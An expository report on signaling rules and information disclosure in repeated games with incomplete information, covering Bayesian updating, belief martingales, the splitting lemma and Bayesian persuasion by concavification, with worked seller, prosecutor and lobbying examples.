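# Signaling rules and information disclosure in repeated games

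## What a signaling rule is and what it means to commit to one

In a repeated game with incomplete information, the same players play a game repeatedly, and at least one of them knows something about it that the others do not. A firm may know its own production costs, a government the size of its arsenal, or a seller the quality of its goods. The informed player wants to use what it knows, but its opponents watch its actions and draw conclusions from them. A signaling rule is a plan for controlling what they learn. For each thing the player might know, the rule sets the probability that the player sends each of several messages. The player whose information the rule discloses is the sender, and an opponent who sees the messages and then acts is a receiver.

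The theory came out of Cold War research on gradual disarmament, which the game theorists Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns did under contract to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1965 and 1968. Aumann explains in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995), the book that collects the reports, that neither side could know what an agreement was worth to it because neither knew the other's arsenal or its capacity to build weapons. Sorin recalls in a review of the book that the Princeton firm Mathematica submitted the reports in 1966, 1967 and 1968, and that scholars quoted them for decades although hardly anyone could get a copy. According to Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, a main theme of this work was that American forces would reveal their information by using it, which could be disastrous in the long run. This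 hardly matters in a single encounter, but over many encounters the opponent has time to adjust.

### The basic model

Renault's encyclopedia article *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, which shares the book's title, gives the standard set-up. Before play starts, chance draws a state k, which affects payoffs and which at least one player does not know. Everyone knows the prior p, which gives the probability of each state. Each player then receives private information, which may be the state itself or nothing at all. In every period, the players simultaneously choose actions in the same stage game. The state k and the action profile a (one action for each player) determine each player's payoff, g(k, a). Before the next period begins, each player learns something about what has happened.

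The example throughout is a seller and a buyer. The seller has brought out a new machine, which is either good or bad. The seller knows which, but the buyer thinks the chance that it is good is 1/3. Each week the buyer decides whether to buy one unit at a price of 1. A good unit is worth 2 to the buyer and a bad one is worth nothing, so the buyer buys if it thinks the machine is at least as likely to be good as bad. The seller earns 1 on every sale, whatever the quality. The buyer ships the machines abroad and does not hear how they perform, which the model allows because players need not observe their own payoffs during the game.

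A history is the full record of play up to some date, including the state, every action and everything each player has learned. Usually no player sees all of it. A player's strategy therefore assigns an action, possibly chosen at random, to each private record the player might hold.

Two common ways to add up payoffs over time are the average over T periods, (1/T) Σ g(k, aₜ), and the discounted sum, λ Σ (1 − λ)ᵗ⁻¹ g(k, aₜ), where λ lies between 0 and 1 and a low λ means the player is patient. With λ = 0.1, the first period has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09, the third 0.081, and so on. The choice affects communication. If only the long-run average counts, a player can use its first hundred actions to spell out a message without lowering its payoff, which is why, as Forges notes, early actions in such games can work as signals at no loss to the player. Under discounting, any payoff the player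 gives up in those periods lowers its total.

In the basic model, chance draws the state once. In other versions, chance draws it repeatedly, as when a new batch of machines arrives every week. In *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021), for example, chance draws a state at each stage, and what a player privately learns may depend on current and past states and on past signals and actions.

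### The signaling rule

A signaling rule, x(s | k), gives the probability of sending message s when the state is k, for every s and every k. At the start of the basic model the sender's type (everything it privately knows at that date) is simply the state, so the rule has one row per type. The seller might adopt this one:

| Seller's type | "Recommended" | "No comment" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0 |
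| Bad | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The seller always recommends a good machine and recommends a bad one with probability one half. Each row has to add up to 1, but the columns need not. If the two rows were identical, the messages would carry no information, and if each type had its own message, the messages would reveal the type completely. This rule reveals the type partly. A buyer who knows the table and hears "recommended" will put the chance of a good machine at one half. The next section shows the calculation.

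The particular words don't matter, because a buyer who knows that the two labels have been swapped draws the same conclusions as before. A message can also be an action. In one of Renault's examples, the informed player sends a message by choosing one of two actions, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 in one state and the reverse in the other, and then repeating the chosen action forever.

Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, lists "signal", "information structure", "experiment" and "data-generating process" among the names for what this report calls a signaling rule. He also notes that, with a single receiver, the sender never needs more messages than the number of states or the number of receiver actions, whichever is smaller. Two messages are therefore enough for the seller.

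### The signaling function, and where types come from

The rule x covers one sender and one round of messages. In a repeated game, players also learn from play, and what they learn can depend on their actions. The general form is the signaling function q(k, a), which gives, for each state k and action profile a, a probability distribution over what each player privately learns next. If players see each other's actions and nothing else, q puts probability 1 on every player learning a. The rule x is the special case in which the receiver gets message s with probability x(s | k) regardless of the action profile.

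Suppose the buyer comes in every week to try out a demonstration machine. Before each visit the seller either services the machine or leaves it alone, and the buyer cannot tell which. The machine always runs if it is good or has been serviced. A bad machine that the seller has left alone breaks down one time in four.

| State | Seller services the machine | Seller leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Good | "runs": 1 | "runs": 1 |
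| Bad | "runs": 1 | "runs": 3/4; "breaks down": 1/4 |

The seller's action changes what the buyer learns, although the buyer never sees the action. The example also shows that ignoring information differs from concealing it. A seller that never services the machine, good or bad, ignores its information but still reveals it, because bad machines sometimes break down. A seller that services only bad machines uses its information every week and reveals nothing. Sorin describes how Aumann and Maschler encountered this difficulty when they let players learn from a "signaling matrix", which determines the letter announced for each combination of the state and both players' moves. They concluded that the important idea was concealing information, rather than ignoring it. The two are equivalent when players see only actions.

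In *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026), a signal represents only newly arrived information, and players act on their complete private history. A player's type at any date therefore consists of all the signals it has received so far and its memory of its own actions. If the seller has left a bad machine alone twice, the buyer has seen it run both times with probability 9/16 and has seen at least one breakdown with probability 7/16. These are different types of buyer, with different beliefs. The seller does not know which type it faces, so the buyer now has private information, although it started with none.

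On this view, a signaling function is a rule for distributing private types: given the state and the players' current types and actions, it sets the probabilities of their next types. In *Games with a Recursive Structure*, Coulomb studies a model in which the current state and actions jointly determine the probabilities of the next state and of each player's next private signal. He replaces each signal with the beliefs it induces about the state, about the opponent's belief, and so on without end. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, players who keep only those beliefs can guarantee as much as if they also remembered the signals.

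The signaling function may be a fact of nature, like the failure rate of bad machines, or someone may choose it. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* distinguishes the two cases by defining a "base game" that already contains some signals and "expansions" of it in which the players receive more signals.

### What commitment consists of

Commitment means that the sender is bound to a rule chosen before the type is known, and that the receiver knows the rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) builds its model on this assumption. The sender first chooses a rule, which the receiver sees. Chance then draws the state, and draws a message with the probabilities that the rule prescribes for that state. The receiver sees the message and acts.

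The sender must choose a rule before it knows its type, because otherwise the choice itself would give the buyer information. A seller who already knew that its machine was good would pick the rule that reveals everything and be certain of a sale, so a buyer who saw it pick any other rule would suspect that the machine was bad. Kamenica observes that a school, by contrast, can know each student's ability before it sets its grading policy, as long as the student body is large enough for everyone to know the overall distribution of ability.

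The receiver must also observe the rule. If the seller wrote its table down but kept it secret, it would do best to write "recommend" in every row. The buyer would expect this and learn nothing from a recommendation.

The rule must also bind the seller, because when the machine turns out bad and the coin comes up "no comment", the seller would still like to recommend it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender can neither distort nor conceal the result. Their example is a prosecutor who decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question but must report the full outcome to the judge. American law comes close to this, since under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) a prosecutor must hand over evidence that favors the accused.

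A table like the seller's does not show whether the sender has committed to it. Forges points out that an informed player's signaling strategy in a repeated game and a committed sender's experiment are formally the same object, a probability of each message for each type. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the equilibrium concept in Aumann and Maschler's work implicitly allows for commitment. Forges disputes this, and she is right on the definition used here. The informed player in a repeated game knows the state and chooses every message itself. In equilibrium its opponents correctly expect its strategy, but the player follows that strategy only because it cannot gain by deviating.

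Researchers disagree about how often real commitment occurs in practice. Kamenica thinks the assumption fits the institution well in most applications, and a published grading policy is a good example. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, surveyed research on election campaigns, partisan media and lobbying, and judged that commitment models are poorly suited to explaining most of it. Both can be right, because outsiders can read a school's policy and check it against thousands of transcripts, while a lobbyist usually has no comparable policy.

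### Four ways for a seller to inform a buyer

With no information, the buyer doesn't buy, since 1/3 is less than 1/2. The seller's options for changing that depend on which kind of communication it can use.

**Committed signaling.** The seller commits to the rule in the table above. It recommends every good machine and half of the bad ones, so the probability of a recommendation is 2/3. A recommendation makes the buyer just willing to purchase, since an indifferent receiver is usually assumed to do what the sender prefers. The seller's expected payoff is 2/3 a week. The buyer breaks even on average, so it is no better off than if it had heard nothing.

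**Cheap talk.** Now the seller knows its type and may say anything at no cost. It will say whatever gets the buyer to purchase, whether the machine is good or bad, so the buyer ignores it and the seller earns nothing. A proof by Little covers the general case: if the sender cares only about getting the receiver to do more of one thing, no message can get the receiver to do more of it than it would have done anyway. Talk becomes informative when the seller's and buyer's interests overlap. For example, if the seller had to refund unhappy customers and lost money on every bad machine it sold, it would have reason to tell the truth.

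**Disclosure of verifiable evidence.** Here the seller can show a laboratory certificate or stay silent, but it cannot forge one. A seller with a good machine shows the certificate, the buyer takes silence to mean "bad", and the seller makes a sale with probability 1/3. With more than two grades of quality, sellers of middling machines also disclose, because silence would lead buyers to group them with the worst. Unlike a seller who commits to a rule, this seller decides what to show after it knows its type. Kamenica reports a later result with Matthew Gentzkow that connects the two cases. If the sender publicly chooses how much it will find out, and then decides how much of that to reveal through verifiable messages, the outcomes are the same as under full commitment. The seller would order a lenient test that half of all bad machines pass. It could hide a failed result, but a buyer who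 knew about the test would take silence to mean failure.

**Costly signaling.** The seller can offer a long warranty, which costs it 0.2 per unit on a good machine and 1.5 on a bad one. This example ignores the warranty's value to the buyer. No seller of bad machines would pay 1.5 to make a sale worth 1, so the buyer can take the warranty as proof of quality. Sales again happen with probability 1/3, but each now earns the seller only 0.8 after the warranty cost, so its expected payoff falls to about 0.27. The warranty persuades the buyer because its cost differs between the types, even though the seller has made no promise about its messages and has no hard evidence to show.

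A sender's commitment payoff is the most it can get by binding itself to a signaling rule. According to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), no other protocol, including disclosure and signaling, has an equilibrium that gives the sender more. The paper also finds that, except in knife-edge cases, a sender gains from commitment exactly when its best rule involves randomizing, as with the coin toss in the seller's second row. So if a school gains from binding itself to a grading policy, its best policy gives different grades to students whose relevant attributes are identical. If its best policy treats such students alike, the school would do just as well to declare no policy and let teachers grade at their own discretion.

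## Working out what opponents will believe after each message

To predict what a receiver will do after each message, the sender has to work out the belief the message produces and the receiver's best action given that belief.

Bayes' formula gives the belief. If the receiver's prior probability for state k is p(k), message s arrives with total probability

λ_s = Σ_k p(k) x(s | k),

and the receiver's belief in state k then becomes

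p_s(k) = p(k) x(s | k) / λ_s.

The numerator is the probability that the state is k and the sender sends s. Dividing by λ_s gives that probability as a share of all cases in which s is sent. For the seller in the previous section, the probability of "recommended" is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Good machines contribute 1/3 to that total, so after "recommended" the buyer's belief that the machine is good rises from 1/3 to (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. After "no comment" the belief falls to 0, because the seller never says this about a good machine.

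With two types, A and B, it is quicker to work in odds. The odds of A after a message equal the odds before it, multiplied by x(s | A) / x(s | B). Only the ratio matters, so a message that A sends 3% of the time and B 1% of the time shifts the odds as much as one that they send 75% and 25% of the time. The formula does not determine the receiver's belief after a message with λ_s = 0. A committed sender never sends such a message, but a sender that is free to deviate could, so the analyst then has to specify the belief separately.

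The receiver next compares the expected payoffs of its actions at the new belief. Suppose that acting gains G in state A and loses L in state B, while doing nothing pays 0. Acting is worthwhile if pG ≥ (1 − p)L, or equivalently if p ≥ L / (G + L). For the buyer of machines, G and L are both 1, so the threshold is 1/2, as in the previous section. With more actions there are more thresholds. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, gives a receiver five actions. The two extreme actions are bets on opposite states, each paying 10 if right and −8 if wrong, and the middle action always pays 5. The best action changes at beliefs of 1/5, 3/8, 5/8 and 4/5.

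### An example over two periods

A sender is type A or type B with probability 1/2 each. At the start of each period it sends H or L. Type A sends H with probability 3/4 and type B with probability 1/4, independently each period. After each message the receiver decides whether to act. The receiver gains 3 from acting if the sender is type A and loses 7 if it is type B, so it acts only when it believes the probability of type A is above 0.7.

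Every H multiplies the odds of A by 3 and every L divides them by 3. The odds start at 1 to 1. They rise to 3 to 1 after H, a belief of 3/4, and to 9 to 1 after HH, a belief of 9/10. After HL they are back at 1 to 1.

| Messages | Probability | Belief in A after first message | Belief in A after second message | Receiver's action, period 1 | Receiver's action, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
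| HH | 5/16 | 3/4 | 9/10 | acts | acts |
| HL | 3/16 | 3/4 | 1/2 | acts | does nothing |
| LH | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | does nothing | does nothing |
| LL | 5/16 | 1/4 | 1/10 | does nothing | does nothing |

The probability of HH, for example, is 1/2 × (3/4)² + 1/2 × (1/4)² = 5/16. The average belief after one message is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. After two messages, it is 5/16 × 9/10 + 6/16 × 1/2 + 5/16 × 1/10, which is again 1/2.

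The receiver's behavior varies more than its average belief. It acts with probability 1/2 in the first period but only 5/16 in the second, because an L after an H stops it from acting, while an H after an L raises the belief only to 1/2, which is too low for it to act. After a longer run of favorable messages, a single L may not stop the receiver. If L follows HH in a third period, the belief drops from 9/10 to 3/4 and the receiver keeps acting.

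### Why the average belief never moves

The average stays at the prior under every rule. To see this, take the belief p(k) at any date and average the possible next beliefs, weighting each by the probability of its message:

Σ_s λ_s p_s(k) = Σ_s p(k) x(s | k) = p(k) Σ_s x(s | k) = p(k).

The first step substitutes Bayes' formula, and the last uses the fact that each row of a signaling rule sums to 1. The same argument applies in the next period, with the posterior as the new prior, even if the sender's rule for that period depends on everything that has happened so far. The receiver's belief is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. This requires a fixed state, since a belief about a changing state can drift even when no message arrives.

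The average is calculated from the point of view of the receiver, or of anyone else who does not know the sender's type. A sender that knows it is type A will send H with probability 3/4, so it expects the receiver's belief in A to be 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8 after one message and, by the same calculation, 7/10 after two. A type B sender expects 3/8 and then 3/10. The two types' expectations average to 1/2 in each period.

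Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* that this holds generally. If the true state is k, the expected posterior for k is never below the prior, and it equals the prior only if the message is uninformative. In one short proof, the expected posterior is written as p(k) Σ_s λ_s r_s², where r_s = x(s | k) / λ_s. The average of the r_s, weighted by λ_s, is 1, and the average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the sum is at least 1. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) extends the comparison from the average to the whole distribution. For any threshold, the receiver's belief in a state is at least as likely to exceed it when that state is true as it is overall. In the example, the belief in A ends above 0.7 with probability 9/16 if the sender is type A, compared with 5/16 overall.

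### Building a rule from the beliefs it should produce

A sender usually wants to start with beliefs that would make the receiver act as the sender wishes, then find a signaling rule that produces them. The splitting lemma, which Tomala credits to Aumann and Maschler and dates to 1965, shows that such a rule exists for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior.

**Splitting lemma.** Suppose that p = Σ_s λ_s p_s, where the weights λ_s are positive and add up to 1. Then the rule

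x(s | k) = λ_s p_s(k) / p(k)

sends message s with probability λ_s, and the receiver's belief after s is p_s.

The entries of x are nonnegative, and each row adds up to Σ_s λ_s p_s(k) / p(k) = p(k) / p(k) = 1, so x is a proper rule. The total probability of message s is Σ_k p(k) x(s | k) = Σ_k λ_s p_s(k) = λ_s, because the probabilities in p_s add up to 1. Bayes' formula then gives p(k) x(s | k) / λ_s = p_s(k), as required. A state with p(k) = 0 never occurs, so its row can be any probability distribution.

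The lemma and Bayes' formula both come from the equation p(k) x(s | k) = λ_s p_s(k), where each side is the probability that the state is k and the message is s. Solving for the posterior p_s(k) gives Bayes' formula, and solving for the rule x(s | k) gives the lemma.

For two types and two messages, the recipe is as follows.

1. Choose a high posterior r and a low posterior q, one on each side of the prior p.
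2. Set the probability of the high message to λ = (p − q) / (r − q).
3. Type A sends the high message with probability λr / p, and type B with probability λ(1 − r) / (1 − p). Each type otherwise sends the low message.

If the sender in the example wants posteriors of 0.8 and 0.3, then λ = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Type A sends the high message with probability 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.64, and type B sends it with probability 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.16. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if that belief reaches 0.5. To produce posteriors of 0.5 and 0, the prosecutor needs λ = 0.6. The investigation must incriminate every guilty defendant and incriminate an innocent one with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7.

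Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors "Bayes plausible" if it averages to the prior, and show that Bayes' formula imposes no other restriction. If one message raises the belief, another must therefore lower it. A belief that starts at p also cannot rise to r with probability greater than p / r, because the average would then exceed p even if the belief fell to 0 in all other cases. With a prior of 1/2, for example, no rule can raise the receiver's belief to 9/10 with probability greater than 5/9.

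In a repeated game, the sender can apply the recipe again to each new posterior. Renault observes that this lets the sender produce essentially any martingale that starts from the prior. For instance, the sender could split 1/2 into 3/4 and 1/4, then switch to nonrevealing play, which keeps the belief unchanged.

### How much beliefs can move in total

A belief that has to average out to its present value and stay between 0 and 1 cannot keep making large moves. To measure the limit, write p_t for the belief in one particular state after t messages. Expanding the square of the next change gives

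E[(p_{t+1} − p_t)²] = E[p_{t+1}²] − 2E[p_t p_{t+1}] + E[p_t²].

By the martingale property, the expected value of p_{t+1} given the history is p_t, so the middle term equals −2E[p_t²], and the right-hand side reduces to E[p_{t+1}²] − E[p_t²]. When these differences are added up over T periods, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

Σ E[(p_{t+1} − p_t)²] = E[p_T²] − p².

Since p_T lies between 0 and 1, its square is at most p_T, so the expected value of p_T² is at most the expected value of p_T, which is p. The sum is therefore at most p − p² = p(1 − p) for any number of periods and any rule the sender uses.

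A bound on the ordinary size of the changes follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a set of numbers is at most the square root of the average of their squares:

(1/T) Σ E|p_{t+1} − p_t| ≤ √(p(1 − p) / T).

With a prior of 1/2, the opponent's belief moves by an average of at most 0.05 per period over 100 periods and 0.005 over 10,000. In zero-sum games, the same bound limits how much an informed player can gain because the game is finite.

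In the example, the first message always moves the belief by 1/4, which contributes 1/16 to the expected sum of squares. The second message moves it by 3/20 with probability 5/8 and by 1/4 with probability 3/8, which contributes 3/80. The total is 1/10, well below the limit of 1/4. The average absolute movement per message is (0.25 + 0.1875) / 2, or about 0.22, and the bound is about 0.35.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, work through the same two-period process and explain why it uses only part of the allowance. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p) and prove that expected squared movement always equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example, uncertainty starts at 0.25 and averages 0.15 after two messages. If the sender kept drawing new messages forever, the receiver would eventually learn the type, and the squared movements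 would add up to exactly 0.25 on average. If the sender revealed its type immediately, the receiver's belief would move once, by 1/2, which accounts for the whole 0.25.

The sum of the absolute changes has no similar cap. Suppose a rule moves the belief up or down by 0.01 each period, with equal probability, until it reaches 0 or 1. From 1/2 this takes 2,500 periods on average, so on average the absolute changes add up to 25, although their squares still add up to 0.25. Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities*, confirms that total movement can grow in proportion to √T, so the rate in the bound cannot be improved.

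Neyman's main result is a tighter bound on the total movement of beliefs in games with many states. Movement is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all d states. Over T periods, the older bound on total movement was √(T(d − 1)), and Neyman lowers it to √(2T ln d). Suppose the sender knows which of 1,024 equally likely numbers is correct, and each period reveals which half of the remaining numbers contains it. Half of the remaining probabilities drop to zero and the rest double, so total movement is 1 per period and 10 over the ten periods needed to find the number. The older bound is about 101, and Neyman's is about 11.8.

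### Where beliefs end up

The receiver's belief is a martingale that stays between 0 and 1, so it converges with probability 1, though not necessarily to the truth. If both types make a new draw every round, the share of H messages approaches either 3/4 or 1/4, and the receiver learns which type it faces. In Renault's example from the previous section, the informed player draws only once, with the same probabilities, and repeats the chosen action forever. The belief goes to 3/4 or 1/4 and stays there. A quarter of the time it permanently favors the wrong state, even though the receiver updated correctly, because a quarter of the senders that play the first action are of the less likely type.

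The chance of being badly misled is small, however. Francetich and Kreps show that the belief in the true state falls below ε with probability at most ln p / ln ε, which is about 15% for a prior p of 1/2 and ε = 0.01. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit of 2%. Whenever the belief in a state is below 0.01, that state is true less than 1% of the time, so the probability that both occur is less than 0.01. Dividing by the prior of 1/2 limits the probability of such a low belief to 2% when the state is true.

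The bound on squared movement also limits how many times a sender can substantially change the receiver's belief. From a prior of p, the expected number of moves of at least δ is at most p(1 − p) / δ². With a prior of 1/2, the belief therefore moves by 0.1 or more at most 25 times on average, even in a game that never ends. A single play of the game can have more such moves, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that the sum of squared movements exceeds about 2.07 in at most 5% of cases, so the chance of more than 207 such moves is also at most 5%.

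A small change in belief can still change the receiver's action near a threshold, but the choice of action then makes little difference to its payoff. In the two-period example, acting at a belief of 0.69 instead of 0.7 lowers the receiver's payoff by only 0.1. The receiver could therefore reconsider its action only when its belief has moved by some set amount. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, construct a strategy of this kind for the uninformed player. Because beliefs converge, the player revises its play only finitely many times, with probability 1.

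Even a receiver that never learns the type comes to predict the sender's messages well. *Merging, Reputation, and Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Sorin, 1999) gives a new proof of a result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. If the receiver's prior gives the true type at least some minimum probability, its forecasts of the next message are off by more than a given amount in only a limited number of periods, except on paths with a small total probability. The limit depends on the minimum prior probability, the size of the error and the probability of the excepted paths, but not on the rule. This happens because the receiver's forecasting errors move its beliefs. At a belief of 1/2, the receiver expects H with probability 1/2, while type A sends it with probability 3/4, and the next message moves the belief by 1/4. At 9/10, the receiver expects H with probability 0.7, which is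 nearly right for type A, and the expected move is only 0.09.

### Why the receiver has to know the rule

All these calculations use x(s | k), which the messages alone do not determine. The messages HH, for example, lead to different beliefs under different signaling rules.

| Rule | Belief in A after HH, from a prior of 1/2 |
|---|---|
| A sends H with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, drawn afresh each period | 9/10 |
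| The same probabilities, but the sender draws once and repeats the message | 3/4 |
| A sends H with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, drawn afresh each period | 1/10 |
| Both types always send H | 1/2 |

In the second row, the repeated H adds no information because both types were certain to repeat it. A receiver with a threshold of 0.7 would act under the first two rules and do nothing under the others.

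Renault notes that, when players observe each other's actions, the uninformed player's strategy does not affect the posterior after a given history. That player did not know the state, so the probabilities of its moves are the same in every state and cancel out of Bayes' formula. The informed player's strategy does affect the posterior, and Castellon Koltun and colleagues point out that their uninformed player must know that strategy to track its beliefs. They add that there may be no single strategy for the uninformed player that does well against every strategy the informed player might use.

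The martingale property does not protect a receiver that has the wrong rule in mind. Suppose the receiver believes the sender follows the first row of the table, but both types actually send H every time. Its belief that the sender is type A is certain to rise to 3/4 and then 9/10, and it starts to act, although it has learned nothing and the true probability of type A is still 1/2. No sender could move the belief of a receiver that knew the rule in a predictable direction. A receiver that has to learn the rule from past messages can make such errors while it learns.

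An outsider can sometimes detect these errors without knowing the rule, because squared movement and the fall in uncertainty should match on average. The misled receiver's squared movements total 0.085, while its uncertainty falls by 0.16. A gap like that across many receivers would show that something was wrong. One period would not be enough here, because the two quantities are always equal when a belief starts at 1/2. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. In prices from Betfair, a large sports betting market, the two quantities were nearly equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed high-frequency changes that looked like trading noise.

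## Testing whether disclosure benefits the sender

There are infinitely many signaling rules, so a sender cannot find the best one by checking the receiver's response to each. Kamenica and Gentzkow use a single graph instead. Their method works because the receiver's action depends only on its belief and the sender can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior.

Let w(k, a) be the sender's payoff when the state is k and the receiver takes action a, and let a(p) be the receiver's best action at belief p. The sender's payoff at belief p with no further disclosure is then

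v(p) = Σ_k p(k) w(k, a(p)).

Kamenica points out that the receiver's belief affects the sender's expected payoff in two ways. It determines the receiver's action, and it gives the true frequency of each state among the cases in which the receiver holds that belief. If the sender cares only about the action, the second effect disappears.

With two states, the test has five steps.

1. Compute v(p) for every belief from 0 to 1.
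2. Draw cav v, the smallest concave function that lies nowhere below v. It follows v in some places and bridges the dips with straight lines.
3. Compare the two at the prior. If cav v(p) is greater than v(p), the sender gains from disclosure, and the difference is the size of the gain. If they are equal, no rule beats silence.
4. If there is a gap, find the straight line that passes over the prior. The beliefs at its two ends, where it meets v, are the best posteriors.
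5. Build the rule that produces those posteriors, using the splitting lemma.

Drawing cav v is called concavification. *Slow persuasion* (2019) summarizes the test as a rule that the sender should produce two beliefs if cav v exceeds v at the prior, and one otherwise.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example from the previous section, the judge initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, and so convicts if this probability is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

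The function v is therefore 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 up. Its concavification rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, then stays at 1. At the prior of 0.3, v is 0 and cav v is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the prosecutor gains 0.6 from disclosure. The line over the prior ends at beliefs 0 and 0.5, which the rule from the previous section produces by incriminating every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones.

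| Investigation | Judge's belief afterwards | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
| Reveals everything | 0 or 1 | 30% | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 0 or 0.5 | 60% | 70% |

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows that half of them are innocent, but no other response would produce more correct verdicts. The investigation leaves the judge no better off than without it, because it replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions.

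Partial disclosure can benefit the sender even when full disclosure is no better than silence. In an example from Forges, the receiver has four actions, which give the sender 2, −1, 1 and 0 in state 1 and 0, 1, −1 and 2 in state 2. As the receiver's belief in state 1 rises, the receiver switches from each action to the next at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The sender's payoff v is then 0 at beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1, with peaks of 1/2 at beliefs 1/4 and 3/4. From a prior of 1/2, silence and full disclosure both give the sender 0, while a rule that produces the beliefs 1/4 and 3/4 gives 1/2.

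### Why no rule can do better

Suppose a rule x(s | k) sends message s with total probability λ_s and produces the posterior p_s. The sender's expected payoff is

Σ_k p(k) Σ_s x(s | k) w(k, a(p_s)) = Σ_s λ_s Σ_k p_s(k) w(k, a(p_s)) = Σ_s λ_s v(p_s),

where the first step uses p(k) x(s | k) = λ_s p_s(k). The payoff depends on the rule only through the posteriors and their probabilities. It cannot exceed cav v(p), because

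Σ_s λ_s v(p_s) ≤ Σ_s λ_s cav v(p_s) ≤ cav v(Σ_s λ_s p_s) = cav v(p).

The first inequality holds because cav v is at least v everywhere. The second is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average. The final equality holds because the posteriors average to the prior.

The sender can also get this much. Let V(p) be the most it can get from any rule at prior p. V is at least v everywhere, since the sender can always stay silent. V is also concave. If p is a weighted average of two beliefs, the sender can first split p into those two and then use the best rule at each, so V(p) is at least the weighted average of V at the two beliefs. Since cav v is the smallest concave function that is at least v everywhere, V(p) is at least cav v(p). The two are therefore equal, and cav v(p) is the commitment payoff.

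A best rule exists because the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor. If the judge acquitted at exactly 0.5, the prosecutor could get arbitrarily close to a 60% conviction rate but could not reach it.

### When disclosure pays

If v is concave, then cav v is the same as v, and silence is best for every prior. For example, v is concave when a manager wants effort from an employee whose effort rises with confidence, but at a decreasing rate. Bad news then lowers effort by more than equally strong good news raises it.

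If v is convex, full disclosure is best for the sender. Any belief is a weighted average of certainties, so when the receiver learns the state, a convex v never falls on average. This holds at every posterior, including those that partial disclosure produces, so revealing everything is always at least as good for the sender as revealing only part.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of lobbying, disclosure can help or hurt the lobbyist, who chooses what study to commission. A politician wants to set a policy as close as possible to the socially best one, ω, which lies between 0 and 1. The lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed target above 1. Each loses the square of the distance between the policy and their ideal. The politician sets the policy at m, the expected value of ω, so the lobbyist's expected payoff is (2α − 1)m² plus terms whose average is the same for every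 study. This payoff is convex in the politician's belief if α is above 1/2 and concave if α is below it. The lobbyist should therefore commission a fully revealing study if its ideal policy moves more than half as much as the socially best one, and otherwise no study at all. Even an extreme ω* doesn't affect this choice, because it appears only in the terms whose average is fixed.

Real industry-funded studies often seem to favor the industry, which fits neither prediction. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort the results afterwards, or that actual payoffs differ from those in the model.

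The sender also does best by revealing nothing when the receiver's gain is always the sender's loss. Information cannot hurt a receiver that simply makes a decision, so the receiver's payoff is convex in its belief, and the sender's payoff, its negative, is concave. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026) proves that completely opposed payoffs lead to uninformative signaling.

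When v is neither concave nor convex, as in the prosecutor example, Kamenica and Gentzkow have another test that needs no graph. There is information the sender would share if, at some belief q, it would rather have the receiver act on q than on the prior:

v(q) > Σ_k q(k) w(k, a(p)).

If no such belief exists, every message leads to an action the sender likes no better than the receiver's original action, so disclosure cannot help. If one exists, the sender gains as long as the receiver's action stays the same for all beliefs near the prior. The sender sometimes moves the belief to q and otherwise moves it slightly in the opposite direction, where the receiver still takes its original action. The sender loses nothing on average from the small move, because its payoff from a given action is linear in the belief. For example, the prosecutor could split 0.3 into 0.5 and 0.2. The judge would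 then convict with probability 1/3, instead of always acquitting as under silence. Moving the lower belief down to 0 raises the conviction rate to 0.6.

With finitely many actions, the condition on nearby beliefs almost always holds, because only a negligible share of priors put the receiver exactly on a threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow caution that the sender's gain may be very small when there are many actions. The condition never holds when the receiver can adjust its action continuously, as the politician does, so the sender then has to look at the shape of v.

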